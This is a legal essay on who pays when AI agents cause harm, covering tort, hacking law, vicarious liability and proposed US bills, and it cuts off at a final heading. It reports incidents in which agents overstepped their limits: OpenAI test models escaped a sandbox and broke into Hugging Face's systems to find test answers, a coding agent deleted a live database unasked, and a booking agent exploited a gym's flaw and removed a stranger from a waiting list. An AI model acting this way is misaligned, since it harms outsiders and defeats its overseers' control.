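# Who pays when an AI agent causes harm: liability of developers, deployers and operators

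## Who stands behind an AI agent, and what does tort law ask of them?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, spending money or changing data, with little human approval of each step. If an action harms someone, the victim cannot sue the agent, because courts do not recognise it as a legal person, and it owns nothing to pay with. Liability law determines whether the victim bears the loss or a person or company behind the agent must pay for it. Most of the relevant law is tort law, which covers civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which a victim can claim compensation.

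Several companies are usually involved in building and deploying an AI agent. *Agentic AI*, a briefing from the law firm Mallesons, describes agents as generative AI models with access to tools and greater autonomy to act. Often one company trains the model and another adds the tools, and a third may deploy the agent.

### The chain of parties

The *developer* trains the underlying model. Training largely determines what the model can do, which requests it refuses and how it tends to behave when it meets an obstacle. The developer also decides how much to test the model before release, but rarely knows which systems the model will later interact with.

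The *integrator* builds a working agent on the developer's model by adding tools, instructions and permissions. Whether the agent holds a key to a live database, and whether it must ask a human before deleting anything, are mostly the integrator's choices. The *deployer* is the business that puts the agent to work for its own purposes or offers it to its customers. It picks the job, and so decides who might get hurt if the job goes wrong. The *operator* directs or supervises the running agent from day to day, and is normally the party best placed to notice trouble and stop it. An operator may be the deployer itself, a contractor or a private user. (Statutes do not always use the word this way. In the EU's AI Act, "operator" covers nearly everyone in the chain, from the provider of a system to its importer.)

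One company can fill several of these roles. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds another, the cloud provider that hosts a model. It also points out that open-source models make liability even harder to allocate, since a business can build its own agent on a model that somebody else released and a third company hosts.

The precautions depend on one another. A developer can train a model to ask before it takes a destructive step, and an integrator can then instruct it to proceed without asking. An operator may watch an agent carefully but believe its permissions are far narrower than they are. After an accident, each party can therefore point, often with some justification, to something another party could have done.

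### What a tort claim is for

Tort law has two aims that matter here, compensation and deterrence. Compensation puts the victim, as far as money can, in the position they would have been in without the wrong. Deterrence works by giving a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes a reason to spend money on preventing it. A damages award serves both aims because the defendant pays the victim. Other legal tools can serve one without the other. A fine paid to the state may deter harm but gives the victim nothing, and a public relief fund pays victims without making anybody more careful.

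That link breaks when the defendant cannot pay. Lawyers call a party *judgment-proof* if its assets and insurance are too small to cover the damages a court would award. The part of the victim's loss that nobody pays is the *compensation gap*. Deterrence also weakens, because a company with only $1 million can lose no more from a $10 million accident than from a $1 million one.

A victim's claim also depends heavily on whether they had a contract with the party they sue. A business that buys an agent can negotiate over what the supplier promises, and can sue if the supplier breaks a promise. It will often have accepted a cap on the supplier's liability as well, commonly tied to the fees it has paid. An outsider is generally not bound by a cap that two other companies agreed to, but has no promise to enforce either, so they must show that tort law protects them against this defendant for this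 kind of loss. The outsider's claim is the harder test of any liability rule because they also had no chance to choose a more careful supplier or to ask for a lower price in return for the risk. The companies in the chain may still have agreed among themselves who will finally bear a loss that one of them has to pay.

Courts give the strongest protection against bodily injury, slightly less against damage to physical property, and the least against pure economic loss, which is financial loss that does not flow from injury to the claimant's own person or property. In negligence, courts in England and most American states refuse to compensate pure economic loss except in special circumstances, largely because they fear that one careless act could expose a defendant to unlimited claims.

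In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to a steelworks. The Court of Appeal awarded the works £368 for metal damaged in the furnace and £400 for the lost profit on that metal. It refused £1,767 for the profit on four further melts that the works could not process while the power was off. That loss was also foreseeable, but it did not follow from damage to the works' property.

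Data is what software agents are most likely to destroy, but its loss does not fit clearly into either category. American courts have disagreed about it in insurance disputes. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona held that a company whose computers lost their programming in a power cut had suffered physical damage. Three years later, in *America Online v. St. Paul*, a federal appeals court held that software and data are not tangible property. If a court follows the second view, the owner of a wiped database may be unable to recover the loss, as the steelworks was for its four unprocessed melts.

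### The running case

An invented case allows the rules to be compared on the same facts. A freight broker uses a scheduling agent to find delivery slots for its customers. Without being told to, the agent enters a haulier's booking system and cancels the haulier's slots. One of the cancelled deliveries was a hospital's refrigerated medicines. The medicines spoil, and patients who needed them are injured. The hospital and the patients together lose $10 million, which a court would award in full against any party it found liable for the whole loss. None of the victims has a contract with anyone behind the agent, and no insurance covers the loss.

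| Role | In the running case | Controls | Can pay | Unpaid if it alone is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Company that trained the model | Training and testing | Any sum | Nothing |
| Integrator | Firm that built the scheduling agent | Tools and permissions | $5 million | $5 million |
| Deployer | The broker | Purpose | $1 million | $9 million |
| Operator | Contractor running the agent for the broker | Day-to-day supervision | $0.5 million | $9.5 million |

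If the broker, the contractor and the integrator had to hand over everything they own, the victims would collect $6.5 million. So without insurance, any rule that doesn't make the developer liable leaves at least $3.5 million unpaid, however strict it is with the others. Yet the developer may have known nothing about the broker, the haulier or the hospital. Much of the disagreement about liability for agents arises because the parties that made the particular decisions are not the party that has the money.

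The agent entered the haulier's system, but the haulier lost income from cancelled bookings, which looks like pure economic loss. It may well have a weaker claim in ordinary negligence than the hospital, which lost physical goods, or the patients, who suffered bodily harm. In some places, a statute against unauthorised access to computers might give the haulier a separate claim. The $10 million does not include the haulier's losses.

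Several rules could move the loss away from the hospital and its patients. Under *negligence*, a party pays if it failed to take reasonable care and harm resulted. The contractor, for example, might have ignored warnings that the agent was behaving strangely. *Vicarious liability* makes one party pay for another's wrong even if it was not itself at fault, as an employer does for an employee. If courts extended this rule to software, the broker would be the most obvious party to hold liable. A related principle, *enterprise liability*, holds that a business should bear the losses characteristic of its activity, whoever was at fault. *Product liability* makes a producer pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, so it could apply to the integrator and the developer. *Strict liability* is a general term for liability that does not depend on a lack of reasonable care. If more than one party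 is liable, *joint and several liability* lets the victims collect the whole sum from any one of them, and the defendants then settle their shares among themselves.

Lawyers disagree about which of these rules courts will apply and who should be liable under them. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current American law courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Anat Lior of Drexel University also told Axios that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share.

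### Hugging Face: one company in every role

Three events from 2026 show how differently the roles can fall in practice. In the largest of them, a single company filled all four.

On July 16, Hugging Face, a platform where researchers and companies share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets that its users rely on. It was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data, and it did not yet know whose agent system it was.

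Five days later OpenAI identified them as its own. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing internally how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had made the models less likely to refuse such work and left out the filters it applies to its public products. The models got out of the test environment and went into Hugging Face's systems to look for the test's answers. They also used accounts on four other online services, whose owners had no part in the test.

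OpenAI trained the models, equipped them, set their purpose and supervised them. Nobody else in the chain could share the blame, and OpenAI can pay. Hugging Face was an outsider to the test. By its own account, its losses were mainly the costs of rebuilding compromised machines, replacing credentials, hiring forensic specialists and reconstructing an attack that left more than 17,000 recorded events. Neither company gave a figure for these costs in its July statement. Wages and consultants' fees are financial losses, and a court would have to decide whether they resulted from damage to Hugging Face's property or were independent of it.

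The quality of OpenAI's supervision is in dispute. In July OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, reported that by OpenAI's own account the company learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Both could be true if staff saw something odd but did not realise where it had led. How OpenAI learned of the attack would matter a good deal to a court deciding whether the operator had been careful.

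Hugging Face has shown little interest in suing OpenAI. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company told law enforcement about the intrusion before it knew who was responsible, and that its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed there was "no malicious intent". *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". California's attorney general also sued on November 16.

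The state's complaint, as Stanciuc summarises it, alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days and that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. California accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and of misleading the public about its testing. It wants a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of gains, and fines of $2,500 per violation. These remedies serve to deter, and none would compensate Hugging Face or the owners of the four accounts, who would need to bring their own claims.

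### PocketOS: a split chain

PocketOS is a small American company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24 a coding agent deleted its production database, the live database its customers depended on. According to the Australian Computer Society (ACS), Anthropic had developed the model, Claude Opus 4.6; Anysphere had built it into the coding agent, Cursor; PocketOS was using Cursor for its own engineering work; and Railway hosted the data. In the terms used here, Anthropic was the developer, Anysphere the integrator, PocketOS both deployer and operator, and Railway the cloud provider.

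The agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. Without asking, it deleted a storage volume that turned out to hold the live data. The deletion took nine seconds. Jeremy Crane, PocketOS's founder, said at first that three months of reservations were lost. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that some rental firms could not find records for customers arriving to collect their cars. Railway later restored the data, so the lasting harm was probably much smaller than it first appeared: disruption, lost working time and perhaps some lost business.

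Crane said that PocketOS had set explicit safety rules for the agent and that Cursor's safeguards had also failed. He thought Railway's failings were "arguably worse" because its system had carried out the deletion without requesting confirmation. Critics replied that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane answered, "Didn't give it access, it found it," in a post that ACS quotes.

Railway's own account supports part of each story. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the agent's access key carried the widest authority Railway offers. A narrower key would have been enough, but Railway's set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Deletions through Railway's website could be undone for 48 hours, but deletions by the agent's route took effect immediately. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to that route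 too. Railway was in a position to take this cheap precaution, although it had not trained, built, deployed or supervised the agent.

Some of those harmed in this event had contracts with the companies they might sue, while others were outsiders. PocketOS was Railway's customer and a user of Cursor, so its claims against them would begin with the terms it had accepted. The rental firms were customers of PocketOS. They would probably have to sue Anysphere, Anthropic or Railway as outsiders for lost data and lost income, the two kinds of loss that tort law protects against least reliably. The driver at the counter with no car had a contract only with the rental firm. Crane said he had contacted lawyers.

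### The fitness class: a private user

On August 10, ABC News in Australia reported that Andrew, who works for an Australian AI company, had asked an AI agent to book him a place in a popular morning gym class. Sharma (2026), in *AI agent hacks gym booking system*, identifies the agent as OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which Andrew had not asked it to do. The Australian Signals Directorate noted in a public warning the next day that the agent could not reverse the removal (ASD, 2026).

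Anthropic was again the developer. OpenClaw acted as the integrator by supplying the tools that made the model an agent. A private person chose the agent's purpose and was the only human in a position to supervise it; no business deployed it. ASD advised people like him to keep agents to low-risk tasks and review what they do. It also advised businesses that agents may affect to check their own online services for weaknesses.

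This resembles the running case on a smaller scale. An agent with an ordinary scheduling task entered a stranger's booking system and took away somebody else's place. The person who lost the place had no contract with Andrew, OpenClaw or Anthropic. But a place on a gym's waiting list is worth very little, and it is doubtful that negligence law protects it. If the same act had cancelled a delivery of medicines, the victims would have had a claim worth bringing, and the first person to answer it would have been Andrew, a private individual with whatever savings he had.

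## What must a victim prove if liability depends on fault?

The hospital and the patients in the running case would most likely start with negligence, the default rule for accidental harm in American and English law. They would have to show that a defendant owed them a duty of care, that it breached the duty by failing to take reasonable care, that the breach caused their loss, and that loss of this kind was foreseeable. Each point has to be more likely true than not. If they fail to prove any one of them, the claim against that defendant fails, and they must prove the same four points against the next. Which defendant they succeed against matters because only the developer could pay the whole $10 million.

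### Duty of care, and who chose to rely on the agent

A person whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of injury or physical damage normally owes reasonable care to the people at risk, with or without a contract. The hospital and the patients should have little trouble showing that the contractor and the integrator owed them this duty, but the developer is further removed from the hospital and the patients.

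The fullest treatment of the question in England is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published on July 7, 2026. The UKJT is an industry-led body that explains how English law applies to new technology. Its statements do not bind courts, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects this one to influence judges. Another firm, A&O Shearman, says the UKJT accepts that an application's developer could take on a duty of care by issuing software updates, and that a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger". But Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that careless users and the makers of narrowly targeted applications are more likely defendants than the developers of general-purpose models. In the running case, this favours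 a claim against the contractor or the integrator, neither of which can pay in full.

The best-known decision on a company's liability for its own AI system is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot told a passenger, Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket, although the airline's policy did not allow late claims. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for the chatbot's statement. A tribunal in British Columbia called this argument "a remarkable submission", found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

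Moffatt recovered a purely economic loss under the special rules on negligent misrepresentation because he was the airline's customer and had reasonably relied on a statement it made to him. The tribunal that decided his case handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. An English court would probably reach the same result. According to Slaughter and May's summary, the UKJT thinks a court would probably treat what a chatbot says on a business's website as the business's own statement. These rules do not help the hospital much, because nobody there read or relied on anything the scheduling agent wrote.

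The difference between Moffatt and the hospital is central to *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025). A doctor who uses an agent to read scans has chosen it for some advantage, and can check its output or stop using it. Bearing part of the loss when the agent errs would give the doctor a reason to rely on it carefully. A patient who does not know that an agent read the scan has no such choice, and neither does a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car, so leaving the loss with them prevents no accidents.

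Herbosch concludes that outsiders should have a claim against both the developer and the deployer, and that the deployer's duty should increase with what it knows about the agent's limits. He makes a partial exception for agents that benefit society in ways their makers cannot charge for, where insurance schemes or public subsidies might cover some of the cost. Existing negligence law can be more favourable than his proposal to a person who chose to rely on the machine, as *Moffatt* illustrates.

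The haulier is also an outsider, and the rule on pure economic loss may defeat its claim at this first step, however careless the contractor was. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the California Supreme Court used that rule to reject claims by local businesses that lost trade when a months-long gas leak drove residents away.

### Reasonable care and the risk that remains

Courts commonly decide whether a defendant was careless by weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. Suppose that requiring a human to approve every cancellation would have cut the chance of the hospital's $10 million loss by one in a thousand. That precaution would be worth up to $10,000, and a party that could have added it for less was probably careless. The 48-hour delay that Railway put on deletions after the PocketOS incident is a precaution of this sort,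 and a court can understand it without knowing how a model works.

A court can judge many of the contractor's and the integrator's decisions in this way, such as which alerts to act on and what access to grant. Training is harder to judge because a model may misbehave even after its developer has done every test that other developers do. The victims must then identify something more that a reasonable developer would have done. An essay in Noema, written before OpenAI released GPT-5, gave the example of a user who breaks through that model's safeguards to run a scam. If OpenAI had done the standard training and testing, it would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

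If all four parties in the running case took reasonable care and the agent cancelled the delivery anyway, the hospital and the patients would collect nothing. Their $10 million loss would go uncompensated even though the developer could pay all of it. Insurance for the smaller firms would not help, since a liability insurer pays only when its customer is liable.

Ryan Calo is more hopeful about negligence. He told Axios that it can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. An old case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), supports his view. An American appeals court held the owner of two tugs responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up the weather forecast, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time. The court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. By that reasoning, a developer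 could not escape liability simply by showing that its competitors tested no more than it did.

The standard of care can also rise as the technology improves. Herbosch argues that a doctor may be negligent for using an agent that outperforms human doctors if a clearly better one was available. Calo's argument works best where a precaution that would have helped is already known, as radios were in 1932. For some kinds of misbehaviour by AI models there may be no reliable remedy yet, and a court can hardly blame a developer for leaving it out.

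### Causation, and evidence in the defendant's hands

The usual test of factual causation is whether the loss would have happened *but for* the defendant's carelessness. This test can produce odd results when several parties are behind one agent. Suppose the developer carelessly failed to train its model to ask before taking a destructive step, and the integrator carelessly instructed the agent to proceed without asking. Better training would not have prevented the loss, because the integrator's instruction would have overridden it. Leaving out the instruction would not have prevented it either, because the model would not have asked anyway. Under a strict but-for test, neither party caused the loss.

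Courts sometimes relax the test to avoid such outcomes. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords allowed claims by workers who had developed an asbestos cancer after several employers negligently exposed them, although nobody could show which employer's asbestos had caused the disease. English judges keep exceptions like this narrow. But Deka Chambers' *You could be liable for not using AI* (2026) finds no reason why the law's allowance for damage caused by several wrongdoers together could not apply to AI.

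The victims also face the more ordinary obstacle of proof. To show what would have happened with better training or closer supervision, they need to know why the agent cancelled the slots. Freshfields notes that a system may be too opaque for anyone to find this out, although the UKJT does not regard the difficulty as unique to AI. Herbosch compares it with medical negligence, where courts routinely decide cases without knowing for certain how a patient would have fared with better treatment.

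The defendants also hold the best evidence. The contractor has the activity logs, the integrator has the instructions and permissions, and the developer has the test results. American courts can compel parties to hand over this evidence once a lawsuit has begun, but victims may need experts to interpret it and must already know enough to choose whom to sue. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), written by lawyers, advises companies to document every decision about safeguards before making it, because a written risk analysis can be a good defence. The analysis can also be the victim's best evidence if it identified the danger and the company went ahead anyway.

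Anat Lior argues that a court need not always look inside the system. If an autonomous car runs a red light, she told Axios, the circumstances alone may establish fault. Lawyers call this inference *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". In the classic English case, *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who did not have to explain what made it fall. The inference normally applies only if that kind of accident does not happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled the cause.

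The hospital can make a fair case that an agent run by careful companies does not cancel a stranger's medicine delivery. Control is harder to prove because it was split among four parties. A Californian precedent, *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), might help. A patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder, and the court allowed an inference of negligence against all the doctors and nurses who had been in charge of him while he was unconscious, leaving each to explain what had happened. But those defendants had treated one patient together, and courts have been reluctant to extend the decision to companies that barely know of one another.

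In 2022 the European Commission tried to ease these problems by proposing an AI Liability Directive, which covered fault-based claims for damage caused by an AI system's output or failure to produce one. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for stronger rules, said that gathering evidence about AI systems can be difficult or impossible for victims. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. Courts could also have presumed, in certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the system's output, but victims would generally still have had to prove the fault itself. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Victims in the EU therefore depend on each country's fault rules and the EU's separate law on defective products.

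### When nobody foresaw what the agent would do

The contractor would probably argue that no reasonable person could have expected a scheduling agent to get into another company's system. The argument's success depends on how precisely the court describes the event. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but burns from a paraffin lamp were foreseeable, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability.

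Even if nobody foresaw that this agent would cancel this hospital's medicines, it is much easier to foresee that an agent built to obtain delivery slots might take somebody else's. Herbosch thinks that the type of output an existing AI system will produce is generally foreseeable, even when the particular output is not. The defence that the harm was unforeseeable also weakens with each publicised incident. Since the gym incident in Australia, a company running a similar agent could hardly call such behaviour unimaginable.

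Defendants can also argue that the agent's own decision was an *intervening cause*, an independent act that breaks the chain between their carelessness and the loss. According to Freshfields, the UKJT treats misuse by people differently from autonomous acts by the AI. An AI developer will usually not be liable when criminals misuse its model, just as a knife manufacturer is not generally liable for a stabbing, because the criminal's decision breaks the chain. The developer loses that protection if the system was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or if the developer should have prevented the misuse. For autonomous acts, the UKJT thinks it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer, or both, would be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Deka Chambers report that the statement compares an autonomous AI with a child, whose deliberate acts do not usually break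 the chain if an adult carelessly let them happen.

A California statute addresses part of this argument. Under AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) describes this as a policy judgment that responsibility should remain with the people and organisations that design, deploy and benefit from AI. A defendant may still dispute foreseeability and causation, or point to the fault of others. Victims, including the hospital, still have to prove that somebody was careless, and AB 316 does not provide them with evidence of that.

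### Why hacking law leaves a hole

The haulier might seem to have a better claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law. The Act is chiefly criminal, but it also lets people sue for compensation if a violation causes them damage or loss. Alston & Bird explain that companies use such claims to recover the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion, and some of the business they lost. Negligence law tends not to compensate these financial losses.

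However, the Act's main offences require a person to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If an employee of the broker had broken into the haulier's system and cancelled its slots, that employee would have committed a crime. Here the agent did it, and no human intended to enter the system. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning that Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, gave to Bloomberg: when an agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted, existing law may hold nobody responsible.

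Cohen and colleagues think the Act may reach further than that. One provision covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and, as a result, recklessly causes damage. They argue that a company could be reckless if it switches off a capable model's safeguards and leaves it some route to the internet. OpenAI did both in its test before the Hugging Face intrusion. But the provision applies recklessness to the damage, so the access must still be intentional.

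The precedents they cite do not quite fit the running case. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a programmer whose self-copying program spread through university and military computers and did far more damage than he had planned. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a claim over a remote update that had damaged a car's electronics. Morris and Porsche each deliberately sent code into other people's machines, whereas the contractor had asked only for delivery slots.

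No court has yet ruled on criminal liability under the Act for an agent that hacks on its own initiative. Alston & Bird expect the outcome to depend on what the user knew. A user who orders an agent to break in is as guilty as if they had used any other tool. A user who gives vague instructions to an agent with known hacking skills, and deliberately avoids finding out how it gets results, may be guilty through *wilful blindness*, which courts treat as a form of knowledge. If the intrusion surprised the user, intent will be very hard to prove.

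The closest civil decision is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, about an AI browser that shopped in customers' Amazon accounts with their permission. The trial court ordered Perplexity to stop, mainly because the browser kept visiting after Amazon had expressly forbidden it. That order is on hold while an appeals court considers the case. A haulier could rely on the trial court's reasoning if it had already told the broker to keep its agent out, but not if it learned of the agent only when its slots disappeared.

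The Act also protects developers by excluding civil claims for negligent software design, so the haulier could not sue the model's maker under it for careless training alone.

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that if liability depends on intention, and AI systems have none in the human sense, a company could reduce its legal exposure by giving work to a machine instead of a person. They propose objective standards, under which a court could presume that an actor intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or could apply a standard of conduct such as reasonable care. Either way, the people and companies that use the system would be responsible for failing to reduce its risks. Negligence already has an objective standard, so their proposal matters most where the law still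 depends on somebody's state of mind, such as in hacking law.

### The Hawley–Murphy bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to amend the CFAA along similar lines. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would make operators and developers criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent was capable of hacking, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases against both.

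Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes the plan slightly differently, with AI firms liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. The difference matters because "should have known" and "reasonable safeguards" are the language of negligence, and a victim can prove carelessness more easily than recklessness.

On 葉's account, the contractor in the running case would be liable if it had watched the agent break into other companies' systems and left it running, but probably not if it had merely been inattentive. The developer would be more exposed than it is now. Leading developers test their models for hacking ability, so they could seldom deny knowing about it, and the dispute would instead be about whether their safeguards were reasonable. The bill's term "operator" seems to include users who deploy an agent, so it could cover the broker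 as well as the contractor. It is less clear whether an integrator would count as a developer.

The haulier would gain most from the change. The CFAA defines loss largely as computer-related harm, such as the cost of restoring data and revenue lost while a service was interrupted. It is doubtful whether spoiled medicines would qualify. The hospital might still have to rely on negligence unless the bill widened that definition.

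Reports of the bill's progress conflict. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on October 1 that the senators had introduced it. Hawley's press release of the same day, carried by Targeted News Service, uses only the word "announced". A day later LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, referred to plans to introduce it. In all three accounts, the bill is still a proposal. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further and hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care.

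### The administration's preference for existing law

The Trump administration prefers relying on existing liability law to writing new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, takes the same position. The administration has also applied pressure in two other ways, neither of which changed what a victim has to prove. An executive order in June told the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled hacking under the CFAA, and on October 9 a White House group told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm.

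There is a reasonable case for relying on the courts. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told Hawley's subcommittee that the common law is flexible enough to apply old principles of liability to new situations, and the UKJT reached much the same conclusion about English law. But Ohm also warned that the need to prove intent could limit the reach of hacking law, and he urged Congress to go beyond fault-based liability for AI developers.

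Bessent described a stricter rule than the one he was defending. Under negligence law, the creators of an AI model are liable only if the victim can prove they built it carelessly. Under the CFAA, they are generally liable only for intrusions that somebody intended. Congress or the courts would have to change the law to make creators liable simply for what they build and generate.

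## Can an AI agent be treated like an employee whose employer must pay?

The most familiar form of vicarious liability is an employer's liability for its employees. If a delivery driver injures a pedestrian through inattention, the pedestrian can sue the driver's company, even if the company chose and trained the driver well. American lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer".

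The rule already matters in the running case because companies act through their staff. If one of the developer's engineers carelessly skipped a test, the developer is liable for the engineer's negligence. It is much less clear whether software could count as an employee. If the scheduling agent counted as the broker's employee, the hospital would not have to identify any person who was careless.

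### Employment, a wrong and a link to the job

A victim has to show an employment relationship or something close to it, a wrong by the employee, and a sufficient link between the wrong and the job.

Agency and employment both depend largely on control. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of American case law that judges often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the *agent*, agrees to act on behalf of another, the *principal*, and under the principal's control. An agent is also an employee if the principal controls or has the right to control how the agent does the work. An earlier edition listed factors for deciding whether someone is an employee, such as how closely the principal directs the details of the work, how much skill the occupation requires and how long the relationship lasts.

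A business is not normally liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor, someone who works for it but runs their own business. The UK Supreme Court applied this rule in *Barclays Bank plc v Various Claimants* (2020) to a doctor who examined the bank's job applicants. The 126 claimants alleged that he had sexually assaulted them. Barclays arranged the appointments and supplied the form for his reports, but it paid him a fee for each report and no retainer. He was free to refuse an examination, and he had other patients and clients. The court held that the bank was not liable because he was in business on his own account, much like a window cleaner or an auditor.

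The employee must also have committed a tort. The employer's liability derives from the employee's, so if a careful driver hits a pedestrian who ran into the road, neither the driver nor the employer owes anything.

Finally, the employee must have committed the wrong in the course of the job. Under the Restatement, employees act within the scope of employment when they do assigned work or follow a course of conduct that the employer controls. They act outside it when they pursue an independent course of conduct that they do not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. The English test is whether the wrong was so closely connected with the employee's authorised activities that a court can fairly regard it as done in the course of employment.

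In *Trustees of the Barry Congregation of Jehovah's Witnesses v BXB* (2023), the UK Supreme Court applied that test to an elder who had raped a member of his congregation. The elder's relationship with the organisation was akin to employment, since it appointed him, assigned him work and could remove him. But the organisation was not liable, because he committed the rape at his home while abusing a close friendship, not while acting as an elder. The court added that the organisation's greater ability to pay was no reason to extend the rule.

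An employer can be liable for an employee's act even if it had forbidden that act. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company* (1862), a driver pulled across the road to obstruct a rival's omnibus and overturned it, although his employer had told drivers not to do this. The employer was still liable if he had been trying to serve its business. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor published the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues. The supermarket was not liable, because he had been pursuing a private grudge against the company.

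### Lior's case for the analogy

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, argues in detail for extending this rule to AI. She starts from the premise that people create AI systems to do tasks for them. The principal chooses the system's tasks and directs its work, so the system meets most of the traditional criteria for a servant.

Lior's next premise is that an AI system has no activities outside its job. Human employees also run personal errands, so courts need the scope-of-employment test to separate those acts from work. An AI system is at work from the moment someone switches it on. Lior thinks it is more likely to be too loyal than disloyal, and to take extreme measures to finish its task. In her view, nothing it does can fall outside the scope of its employment.

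The remaining premises concern money and incentives. An AI system cannot pay damages, and courts developed vicarious liability partly so that victims could be compensated when employees could not pay. The principal can buy insurance, monitor the system and decide how much to use it. Lior concludes that the principal should be strictly liable. She still argued for applying agency law in 2025, on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier and Lior, 2025).

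She compares two ways of identifying the principal: an Israeli statute based on who sent the agent on its task, and the American emphasis on control. She prefers control and would let courts decide case by case, because a system's designers may have the most control early in its life and its users may have the most later. One agent may therefore have two principals.

The claim that an AI system never leaves its job is open to doubt. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan imagines an agent that goes online to buy supplies for a party, starts an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds them. Ramakrishnan thinks a court would have to strain the doctrine to treat the fraud as within the scope of employment. Lior had in mind systems that each performed one kind of task, and she accepts that the analogy may fail if AI outgrows its role of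 serving people.

So far, though, the incidents fit her description fairly well. The gym agent removed a stranger from a waiting list while booking Andrew's classes, and OpenAI's models went into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to a test that OpenAI had set them. Both cases look more like the omnibus driver's than the vengeful auditor's.

A bigger difficulty is that Lior's conclusion goes further than the doctrine does. An employer pays only if the employee committed a tort. Lior argues that since an AI system cannot be liable, its principal is *primarily* liable, and the victim need not identify anyone else who is. If the victim does not have to show that the system did anything wrong, this is strict liability. Otherwise, courts need a way to decide when software has done wrong. Whether the liability is called vicarious or primary can also affect insurance because, as Lior notes,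 a principal may be able to insure against vicarious liability but not against primary liability for an agent's acts.

### Must an agent be a person?

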